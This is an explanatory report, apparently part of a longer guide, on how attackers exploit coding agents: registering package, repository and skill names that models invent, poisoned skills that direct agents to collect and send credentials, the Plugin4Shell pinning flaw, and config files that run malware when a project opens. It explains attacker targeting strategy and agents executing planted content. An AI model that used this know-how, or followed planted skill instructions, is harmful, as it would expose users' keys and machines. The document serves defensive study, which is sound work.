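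Slopsquatting means registering a package name because models invent it. It resembles typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype. Neither attack requires contact with the victim. A slopsquatter also doesn't need to plant text for an agent to read, because models invent the names on their own.

### Why models invent names

A model writing an install command doesn't check the package registry unless the harness offers a tool for that and the model calls it. Popular package names appear so often in training data that the most likely continuation is usually right. For a less common task, the most likely continuation may be a name that fits the usual naming pattern but doesn't belong to a real package.

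In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes a colleague who asked a model to connect a Node.js project to OrientDB, an uncommon pairing with no obvious package. The model made up plausible package names. Durnas also cites a large 2024 study in which about half of the invented names were pure fabrications, 38% combined two real names, and 13% were close to a misspelling. The study also found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were valid JavaScript packages.

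Python carries an additional risk because a package's name on the registry can differ from the name that programmers use to load it in their code. If a model puts the second name in an install command, the command requests a different package, which may not exist. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula-py`, a tool for extracting tables from PDF files. A model may instead recommend `tabula`, an unrelated text formatter last updated in 2012.

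### Why some inventions are worth registering

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model repeats it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, the study that Durnas draws on, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) therefore took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. According to Socket, a security company, 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns and 39% in none. An attacker could find the repeated names by asking a model ordinary programming questions and looking up the packages it recommends.

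Those figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) offers some evidence that repetition has become less common. It gave newer models prompts from real chatbot conversations and found fewer invented names, which were mostly one-offs rather than names shared by several models. However, its prompts were a narrow selection, taken from conversations that had produced insecure code. A larger experiment in 2026 did find shared names.

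### Rates in 2024 and 2026

That experiment, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), repeats the work of Spracklen and colleagues on newer models. The original 2024 study generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The often-quoted claim in Churchill's (2026) headline, *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, also comes from the 2024 study, so it poorly describes current commercial models.

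Churilov, an independent researcher, used the same prompts, half about Python and half about JavaScript. In April 2026, five models answered each prompt once, producing 199,840 responses. A program extracted the package names from install commands and import statements. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live PyPI and npm registries, using two methods for each registry, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented only if no such package had existed when the model wrote it.

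| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Python responses | JavaScript responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

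The rates in the first column of figures, the ones to compare with 2024, run from 3.6% to 5.0%, between the best model of 2024 (3.59%) and that year's commercial average. DeepSeek, the one open model in the test, no longer stands out. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of package mentions that are invented but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Mara's booking site uses JavaScript, for which about one response in 90 to 170 contained an invented name. Invented names would have appeared several times as often for a Python project.

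Commercial models therefore seem to have improved little on this test in two years, though the comparison is imperfect. The 2024 prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would improve their results. On the other hand, Churilov's program missed some kinds of install command. The models also answered from memory, and a coding agent that looks up package names should do better.

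Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist. The rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had also counted modules that come with Python.

### Why Churilov's figures fell

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Those and the later figures come from the same April responses, so the rates differ because the counting changed, not because the models improved.

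The earlier versions compared names with lists of packages from 2025, so any package published after the lists but before April counted as an invention. They also counted correct import statements as errors when the name in the code differed from the name on the registry. Churilov's corrections reduced the invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and 12 were uncertain cases and a spelling variant.

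After the correction, every model's rate dropped by about a fifth. Spracklen and colleagues extracted names in a similar way, so their 2024 figures probably include some of the same errors. If so, comparing the two studies makes the corrected 2026 rates look slightly better than they should.

### Names that all five models invent

After the corrections, there were 104 package names that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models.

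Churilov suggests that the overlap arises because the companies train on much of the same public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name, and because models apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, the web framework Ember has parts with names such as `@ember/service`, which programmers load in their code but can't install separately. All five models treated some of these as packages.

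Outsiders can't register every name on the list. The four Ember names belong to a part of npm where only Ember's maintainers can publish. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, they replied that PyPI's blocked names and naming rules left 41 of the PyPI names on it, well under half, open to registration. Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the npm names.

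### Does anybody register them?

The list became public by accident on 30 April 2026, a day after Churilov sent it privately to PyPI and Socket, and it stayed public until 7 November. Churilov used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. If it does, they should register the published names more often than the others.

The data don't show that people registered published names more often than unpublished ones. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. Churilov's main test compared published names with similar names that four of the five models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 similar ones.

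This is weak evidence that publication is safe. With so few names, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive that contained it had 20 downloads and one outsider copied the repository.

A registration isn't necessarily an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, so it's unclear whether they were harmless or malicious.

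The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had already removed the malware, so the suggestions didn't lead to live attacks. The names also don't prove that the earlier attackers were slopsquatting. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package, and an attacker targeting human typing errors might choose the same kind of name. But removing a malicious package from a registry doesn't stop models from suggesting its name, since the models suggested these names after the removals.

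### One response in 3,900

The two rates invite a multiplication. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package name in 2.34% of its responses, and people registered 1.1% of invented names within about six months:

0.0234 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00026, or about one response in 3,900.

This is a rough estimate of how often a response would contain an invented name that somebody had since registered. It isn't an infection rate, because most of the registered packages may be harmless, and a malicious package does no harm until a person or an agent installs it. If the one registration known to carry malware were the only malicious one, the figure would be about one response in 98,000. The true figure is probably higher, because Churilov didn't inspect 22 of the packages.

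The multiplication also assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names. That might be fair for people who register names for unrelated reasons, but an attacker who had studied the models would pick the frequent ones. The 104 shared names make up under 5% of all the invented names in Churilov's data but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. If one attacker held all of them, and that share applied to Haiku's responses, the result would be very different:

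0.0234 × 0.42 ≈ 0.0098, or about one response in 100.

No attacker could reach that figure, since the registries block many of these names. Nobody had seriously tried by November, when only one of the 104 names had been registered, and that package was empty. But the gap between one in 3,900 and one in 100 shows that the danger depends much more on which names an attacker chooses than on how many. Finding the names that models invent often is cheap. Churilov puts the cost of a similar search at about $1,160 in model fees, and registering a package is free.

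### HalluSquatting

An attacker can be even more effective by choosing targets that models haven't learned about. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) calls this HalluSquatting, which targets new and popular repositories and skills instead of packages.

A GitHub repository's name has two parts, the owner's account and the project. People usually remember only the project. If Mara asks her agent to clone (download) a trending project, the agent has to supply the owner. If the model guesses an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that account, create a project with the right name and put anything in it.

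Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 projects, 100 times per model and without a search tool. The models got the owner wrong 0.9% of the time for five very well-known projects from 2013 to 2018. They got it wrong 92.4% of the time for the other ten, which dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending projects. For these newer projects, most combinations of model and project never produced a correct answer.

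The paper's abstract reports that models invented up to 85% of repositories and up to 100% of skills, although its detailed results include higher rates for repositories. Attackers can't exploit every wrong answer, because many named an account that already belonged to somebody else and some contained only a placeholder. In 27% of the 6,000 answers about new projects, the owner's account didn't exist, so an outsider could have opened it. Models often made the same guess, using the project's own name as the owner.

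These rates are far higher than Churilov's because the two studies measured different things. Many packages can answer a programming question, and a model will usually choose a well-known one. A request to clone a particular project has only one right answer, and if the project appeared after the model's training data ended, that data can't show who owns it. Spira and colleagues also chose projects likely to cause errors, whereas Churilov averaged over thousands of general questions. A developer who mostly works with older projects would see rates closer to 0.9%.

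Agents get skill names wrong for a different reason. The tests used ClawHub, a skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on users' computers. Each skill has a display title and a separate short name for installation, which may barely resemble each other. Agents turned the title into a plausible short name that nobody had registered, or dropped a word that looked generic. In 127 of 140 attempts across 14 skills, OpenClaw running Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a name that an attacker could register. The researchers picked skills whose names were likely to confuse an agent, so this isn't the rate for the whole marketplace, but one of the 14 was its second most downloaded skill.

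### From a wrong name to a running program

The researchers then tested whether a model's wrong guess could lead to an attack. For repositories, they registered the account that models most often invented for one trending project, then asked six coding tools to clone that project 20 times each. The attack program searched the test computer for files containing saved keys and sent them to the researchers' server.

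| Tool | Model | Runs that fetched the fake (of 20) | Runs in which the attack program ran (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

Some tools read the fake project's README and ran the program immediately. Others did so only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. From there, the attack works like any other that uses a planted document. The results come from one project, chosen because models so often got its owner wrong, so they show what can happen to each tool, not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

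Three personal assistants that use ClawHub (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw) did worse. A program hidden in a fake skill gave the researchers control of the machine in 4 to 10 of every 10 runs, depending on the assistant and model. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 did best. It inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused to run them.

None of this harmed real users, according to the paper. The skills that the researchers uploaded to ClawHub were working copies of the originals, so a stranger who installed one by mistake would have got a working skill, and the team removed them afterwards. According to the ethics section, the public version of the fake repository was a harmless copy, and the team added the attack only on its own computer. But according to another passage, the team briefly put the attack files in the registered repository. Either way, these are proofs of concept, and the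 harmless uploads did not test whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware checks would have caught a real attack.

### Searching before fetching

In 1,381 test runs on Cursor's command-line tool, the agent found the right repository 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it didn't. The model decided whether to search, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But a search supplies the fact the model lacks, and such a large gap is hard to explain any other way.

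Agents don't search reliably, and users can't be expected to know which wording works best with which model. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when asked to clone a project, but in only 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often with the second wording (49% of runs) than with the first (21%).

Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that agent makers build the rule into the download tool, so that it refuses to fetch a repository or skill until a search has taken place. The rule would then work however the user phrases the request, though it would briefly delay each download.

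A search can still give the wrong answer. One of the trending projects shared its name with something else, and Gemini chose wrongly in 39% or 55% of runs, depending on the wording, even though it searched every time. An attacker can also try to make a fake rank highly. ClawHub's search takes a skill's description into account, so a fake with a well-chosen description could rank above the original.

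For packages, the obvious equivalent is to look the name up on the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving models retrieved package information before they answered cut the rate of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Training can also help. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a later paper by Spracklen and others, repeatedly prompts a model until it invents names, then trains it to avoid them. This reduced inventions by 88% without hurting the model's scores on coding tests.

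Both approaches can fail because a registry can confirm that a package exists but not that it is the right one. Schipper looked up four names that researchers had listed as typical inventions, and all four were on PyPI. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on the user's own computer, an automated classifier flagged 179 suggested names as suspicious or missing, and about half turned out to exist. Many of those were probably old or unrelated projects rather than traps. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, it passes an existence check, and a training method that checks names against the registry would teach the model that the name is correct.

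It would be safer for Mara to follow a link from the calendar project's own website, or to check who publishes the package and how long it has been available. An agent could do the same if its maker required it. When Spira and colleagues reported the problem to the makers, Google passed the report to a product team, Cline said it would consider warnings, and Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said it fell outside their bug bounty programmes. A report outside those programmes earns no reward, but the companies may still change their products in response.

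### An invented name that spread by itself

In the experiments so far, each model had to invent a package name itself. The case of `react-codeshift` shows that agents can also repeat a single earlier mistake if somebody saves it in a file they follow.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes searching public code for commands that refer to packages nobody had published and repeatedly finding `react-codeshift`. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for updating old code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced it to a single change to a GitHub project on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift` through npx, a command that downloads a package from npm and runs it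 in one step.

Other people then copied the project. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it was in 237 repositories, none of them major. Most were straightforward copies, but one user had pasted the skill into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to the automated systems that copy and scan every new npm package. Downloads of such placeholders normally then fall to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill. That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether the downloader was an agent or a person following the same instructions. Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did.

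This route doesn't depend on how often models invent package names. A model that never invents one would still run the command if it trusted the skill, and anyone could have found the unclaimed name by searching GitHub, without querying a model.

Documentation written by people can also spread an invented name. Durnas describes an earlier test by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, who noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The real tool installs under a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the README of one of its public projects, so some of those downloads may have come from people who never asked an AI.

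### Malware that may be slopsquatting

Eriksen and Lanyado showed that people or agents will fetch an invented package. There is much less evidence that attackers have exploited this, because establishing a case requires showing that the package is malicious, that models suggest its name, and that the attacker chose the name because models suggest it.

The malicious npm package `unused-imports` meets the first condition and perhaps the second. Its name is a shortened form of a real package's name, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A model could easily shorten the name this way, but a person could too. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas calls it a possible slopsquatting attack but acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended.

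A bigger campaign in August 2026 is less clearly slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that an attacker flooded npm within 48 hours with packages that download malware on Windows, Mac and Linux. The article says only that the names "appear" to be AI inventions or random misspellings, and doesn't show a model suggesting any of them. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* suggests instead that the attacker automatically combined a few recurring terms with other words. That explanation fits the evidence better, since names produced in bulk needn't match anything a model would suggest.

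The closest thing to a real attack is a second-hand story. Churchill writes that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at Softjourn, a software company, and that an attacker had already registered the name and put malware in the package. Softjourn requires staff to check any package an AI recommends. The engineer opened the source code, saw that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install the package.

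## How are real packages, plugins and skills turned against coding agents?

A component that thousands of projects already use has neither of the warning signs that alerted Softjourn's engineer, but an update can still make it malicious.

Attackers get malicious code into established components mainly by taking over a trusted publisher, publishing a convincing copy, or changing a component after someone has reviewed it. These methods are older than coding agents, and several of the 2026 attacks would have worked as well on developers who never use AI. Making agents safer won't do much to prevent attacks like these.

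### What an add-on is allowed to do

Besides skills, add-ons include extensions, which add features to an editor such as VS Code or Cursor, and plugins, which can bundle skills, commands and connectors. A plugin's marketplace entry usually points to a repository that the plugin's author controls.

Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part has the user's full permissions. The parts can also call one another. For example, a skill may start a command, which runs a script, which contacts an outside service, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

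Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts where the agent has already logged in. The skill therefore doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

### Taking over a publisher

An attacker who gets a publisher's secret token can publish under that publisher's name. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) describes tokens that developers had accidentally left in public repositories. A few belonged to accounts on Open VSX, the foundation's registry of editor extensions, and anyone who found them could have used them to publish or alter extensions.

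In September 2026, attackers took over packages from MemTensor, which makes memory add-ons for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the altered packages stole cloud, registry and source-code credentials. One package was a plugin for OpenClaw. According to ClawBeat's brief summary of the story, published under the same title (2026), the plugin's malicious code ran when the agent started or searched its memory, and it received the text of the user's prompt. ClawBeat also reports that the attackers got the publishing tokens through MemTensor's release automation on GitHub.

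The MemTensor takeover was ordinary, although AI gave the attackers a new target and a new moment to run their code. The code in the PyPI package ran as soon as any program loaded the package, so it didn't need an agent.

AI may also be helping the attackers. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to poisoned versions of trusted packages, and that generative AI is making such malware easier to disguise. Better disguise would make the packages more dangerous to everyone who installs them, with or without an agent.

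### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, an attacker distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension through Cursor's marketplace for VS Code extensions, without taking over Anthropic's account. The marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX and delivers them from a cache of stored copies. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, explains that the attacker used a stolen credential to put the altered copies directly into the cache.

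Cursor's *Security notice* from the day of the attack says the marketplace offered the malicious extension from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, just over 11 hours. It names only version 2.1.313, but the updated notice, also published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS.

According to Cursor, at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day. Owen (2026) notes in *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means* that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some of those users may have received the malicious copy without doing anything.

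The extension first collected details about the computer, including the user's name, working folders, Git email address and public internet address. It also collected the names, but apparently not the values, of environment variables, which often hold keys. It then tried to install a backdoor. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login, and tried to switch on the computer's remote-login service and open a connection to the attacker's server. Background scripts retried the connection about once a minute and could keep running after the user removed the extension.

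The backdoor failed on most computers because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on remote login. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to those computers. The attacker's hosting provider has since taken the server offline. Cursor still told affected users to remove the key and the scripts, and to replace any credentials accessible from their computers.

Open VSX never contained the altered copies, and Cursor checked the other extensions in its marketplace and found them authentic. The attacker never reached the system Cursor uses to release its app and updates. Plugins from the Cursor Marketplace, which is separate from the VS Code extension marketplace, were also clean, and Cursor found no evidence of a problem with Anthropic's official distribution.

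This account comes from Cursor, which has an obvious interest in reporting little damage. But the account seems reasonably trustworthy, because the company hired outside forensic experts, published digital fingerprints of the altered files and corrected the list of versions within a day.

The extension attacked its users with an ordinary malicious program. No model followed a planted instruction, and the attacker could have done the same with a spell-checker. The coding agent mattered mainly as an attractive target, because the people who install it tend to have valuable keys on their computers.

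The break-in at Cursor began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Cursor says Fireworks exposed the key. The key gave access to a store of recorded agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few of the recordings still contained credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and eventually found the credential for the marketplace cache.

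A recorded session can include anything the agent read or printed, such as the database password in Mara's settings file. Companies that keep these recordings for training therefore hold a new collection of other people's secrets, which an attacker can steal without breaking into anyone's laptop.

### Copied skills that later turned malicious

An attacker who can't take over a publisher can copy its work. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026) describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers published copies of real skills under names close to the originals. The copies did nothing harmful at first.

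Once the copies had been installed many times, the attackers changed them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the new versions instructed the agent to collect login keys, cloud and database credentials, and publishing tokens, then package them with details about the computer and send them to the attackers. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment and saw them collecting credentials, which showed that the attack was active.

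Defenders had caught the same actor's other attempts within about two hours, and one in July within an hour. But archived pages show the skills on the registry's trending list on 11 July and again later that month, and they were still there on 1 August. This suggests that skills got much less scrutiny than the actor's other attempts.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported, but this didn't delete copies already on people's computers. The researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages with reserved names. TechRadar describes the reserved names as preparation for future attacks, but some may be defensive.

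In this campaign, the attackers could describe in words what they wanted, and the victim's AI agent would find the files and send them. A person following the same skill as a how-to guide would have had to find and send the files themselves, and would probably have noticed the theft. The agent also removed a human check, because few people reread a skill after it updates.

### What an install count shows about victims

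One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, based on adding up the registry's displayed counts across the family. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, Zenity Labs stresses that these are total downloads, not unique victims.

The install count could be far higher than the number of victims. Someone who installed five of the skills would count five times, and a company that sets up fresh machines every night could add to the total each time. Automated scanners also download new components, as Eriksen saw with the placeholder package. An attacker could install a skill repeatedly to push it up the trending list.

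The total also includes installs made while the skills were harmless. Those users were at risk only if their copy later updated or fetched new instructions. Even a malicious copy does nothing until an agent loads it, and the agent may then refuse to follow its instructions.

But a counter can also miss people who got the skill from a colleague or copied it from another repository, so the number of victims could be higher or lower than 1.7 million. The count does show that the skills were prominent in the registry, and users often treat a high count as a sign of quality.

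Cursor's figure of 5,000 is much more informative because it counts users rather than downloads, covers only the altered versions and is explicitly a maximum. But it doesn't measure how many of those users ran the extension. To count victims properly, investigators need evidence from infected computers, the attacker's server or accounts accessed with stolen keys.

### Fake improvements to popular skills

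A copy can also be malicious from the start. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports on TrojanPony, a campaign that the security company AIR described on 26 November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills. Each included a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++ and a malicious library. When the skill started the updater, the updater loaded the library from the same folder, and the library installed password-stealing software.

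AIR found the malicious files in 487 public repositories, but 413 were forks, which anyone can make with a click and never run. Another 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker altered with a stolen GitHub token. Zahn also reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one fake skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

The attacker used the same files in a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI, which suggests that AI changed little except the bait. Skills do give the attacker one advantage, because an agent may start the bundled program as a routine part of using the skill, whereas a gamer has to double-click it.

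Nobody knows what share of skills are malicious, and estimates vary widely. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, a study from the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or about one for every 52 skills. The study's often-repeated figure of 13.4% is the share of skills with at least one critical security problem, which can result from carelessness rather than an attack.

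According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. But Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites a study of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. One actor was behind more than half of those.

These figures differ by a factor of about 100, probably because the researchers looked at different marketplaces at different times and required different amounts of proof. None of them measures Mara's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends mostly on which skills she finds first. The campaign on skills.sh got onto the trending list.

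### Changing a component after its review

A review covers a component only as it was when it was reviewed, and many plugins have no protection against later changes. Red Hat notes that a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

If a skill sends agents to a web page for instructions, whoever controls the page can change those instructions without editing the skill. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill that looked harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR advertised the skill, then replaced the content behind the link. The company says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

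*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, which is independent evidence that it got into circulation. The number of agents is AIR's own claim. The test did no harm, but it shows that scanning such a skill once isn't enough, because the dangerous text didn't yet exist when the scanners examined it.

In other research, AIR counted 925 skills in use whose repositories someone else had taken over. It says this affected 134,000 agents, which again isn't a count of people who lost anything.

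### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against later changes to a plugin is pinning. The marketplace reviews one version and records its commit hash, an identifier calculated from the contents by Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Changing the contents changes the hash, so an agent that installs only the pinned version should always get the reviewed code.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, shows that four major agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but never checked that the code they received was that version. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code.

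In the attack Trent describes, the attacker creates a branch, a separate line of changes, and names it after the pinned hash. Git can then interpret the request as referring to the branch and deliver whatever the attacker put there. The agent still reports that it has installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a related but slightly different flaw.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a plugin repository's owner can replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without any action by the user. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the malicious code could reach people who installed the plugin months earlier, when it was harmless.

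AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the problem in June. According to Trent, Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its report. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it and directed users to its newer tool, Antigravity.

The flaw was serious, but AIR's headline about "millions of agents affected" overstates the danger. An attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim had installed, either by writing the plugin or by taking it over. AIR acknowledges that marketplaces could block the branch trick by accepting only code hosts that forbid such names, which in practice means GitHub. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users whose plugins all came from GitHub were therefore probably safe from it. The millions are people who ran a vulnerable agent, and far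 fewer must have had an exposed plugin. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, and says that customers who used them were not affected.

AIR is right, however, that marketplaces couldn't fully fix the problem, because the missing check belonged in the agent. The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, unrelated to how models behave. Older package managers had already dealt with this risk. For years, npm has compared what it downloads with a recorded fingerprint. The makers of coding agents built a new distribution system quickly and omitted a protection that developers expected from older ones. Automatic updates then removed a chance for a person to check what had changed.

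### Miasma and files that run when a project opens

Mara's laptop could be infected before her agent installs anything. Many editors, agents and package managers read configuration files from a project's folder, and some of these files can contain a command that the program runs automatically, for example when the folder opens or a session starts. The text of an instruction file takes effect only through the model, but these commands run without it, so even a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection wouldn't stop them.

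SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (June 2026) explains how the Miasma worm, a self-spreading program, used these files. In one case, the attacker added six files to mantine-datatable, a real open-source component for displaying tables. One file contained the malware, and the other five only started it. The attacker made the change under the name of GitHub's automation, described it as a routine dependency update, and included a marker that makes automated tests skip it.

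The malware file was 4.3 megabytes, well above the size limit for indexing in GitHub's code search. Someone searching GitHub could therefore find the small files that started the malware, but not the malware itself.

Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of launcher, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the package managers npm, Composer (for PHP) and Bundler (for Ruby). All seven ran the same short command, some when a developer installed dependencies or ran tests, and others when the folder opened or an agent session began. The malware then searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and uploaded them to public repositories that the attacker had created. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories but did not count the developers who opened them.

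In most cases, the editor or agent first asks whether the user trusts the folder. SafeDep says developers click through this question without reading it. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because most people in Anthropic's test approved a plainly dangerous command. If Mara's template had been infected, clicking "trust" could have let an attacker steal her keys before she asked for a booking site.

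Trent reports that related malware adds itself to the settings of Claude Code or VS Code, so it can start again after the developer removes the package that installed it.

Three of the Miasma worm's seven launchers start it through AI tools (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor). The other four use tools that developers also use without AI, so someone who has never used a coding agent could still infect their machine by opening the project folder in VS Code or installing the project's packages.

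### Malicious releases with valid provenance

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen on npm in August 2026. The package is a conventional, non-AI tool that generates the code a web app uses to communicate with a server. All ten versions had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and build process that produced a package, so installing only packages with attestations would not have protected developers from them.

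This is possible because the record shows where a package came from, not whether it is safe. If a thief steals a publishing key and uploads a package from a private computer, the package won't have a valid record from the project's own build system, so a developer who checks can notice. But if the thief gets malicious code into the project's repository or release automation, the project's own system builds the malicious package and signs an accurate record of the build.

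Valid records on all ten versions therefore suggest that the attackers had got into the project's source or release process. An outsider who reaches a release job on a code host can publish versions with valid records without stealing a long-lived publishing key.

AI changed nothing about how this attack worked. Socket's findings don't show that agents installed the malicious versions sooner than people did, though agents may have sped up their spread, because they install so many packages and a malicious release often stays up for only a few hours. A person who took more time and care might not have avoided these versions either, since checking the provenance would have reassured them.

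### When the assistant recommends the package

In September 2026, the security company Mandiant reported an intrusion that involved an AI coding assistant. According to Trent, an attacker took control of an active session with the assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens, other secrets and source code.

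The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm that reached about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also poisoned a package the company published under its own name, which led to a second infection.

Unlike in older attacks, the attacker here didn't need a convincing copy or a high install count, because the developer already trusted the tool that recommended the package. But Trent doesn't explain how the attacker got into the session, and someone with that access might have been able to install the package without the assistant.

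## What can package registries and add-on marketplaces do?

In the intrusion that Mandiant reported, an AI assistant recommended the poisoned package, but the package came from PyPI. A registry or marketplace can refuse, delay or remove a component for everyone at once, including people who approve every request from their agent. This doesn't require making any model harder to fool. But registries are useful largely because nearly anyone can publish quickly, and most safeguards slow down honest publishers or users as well as attackers.

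### Blocking and reserving names

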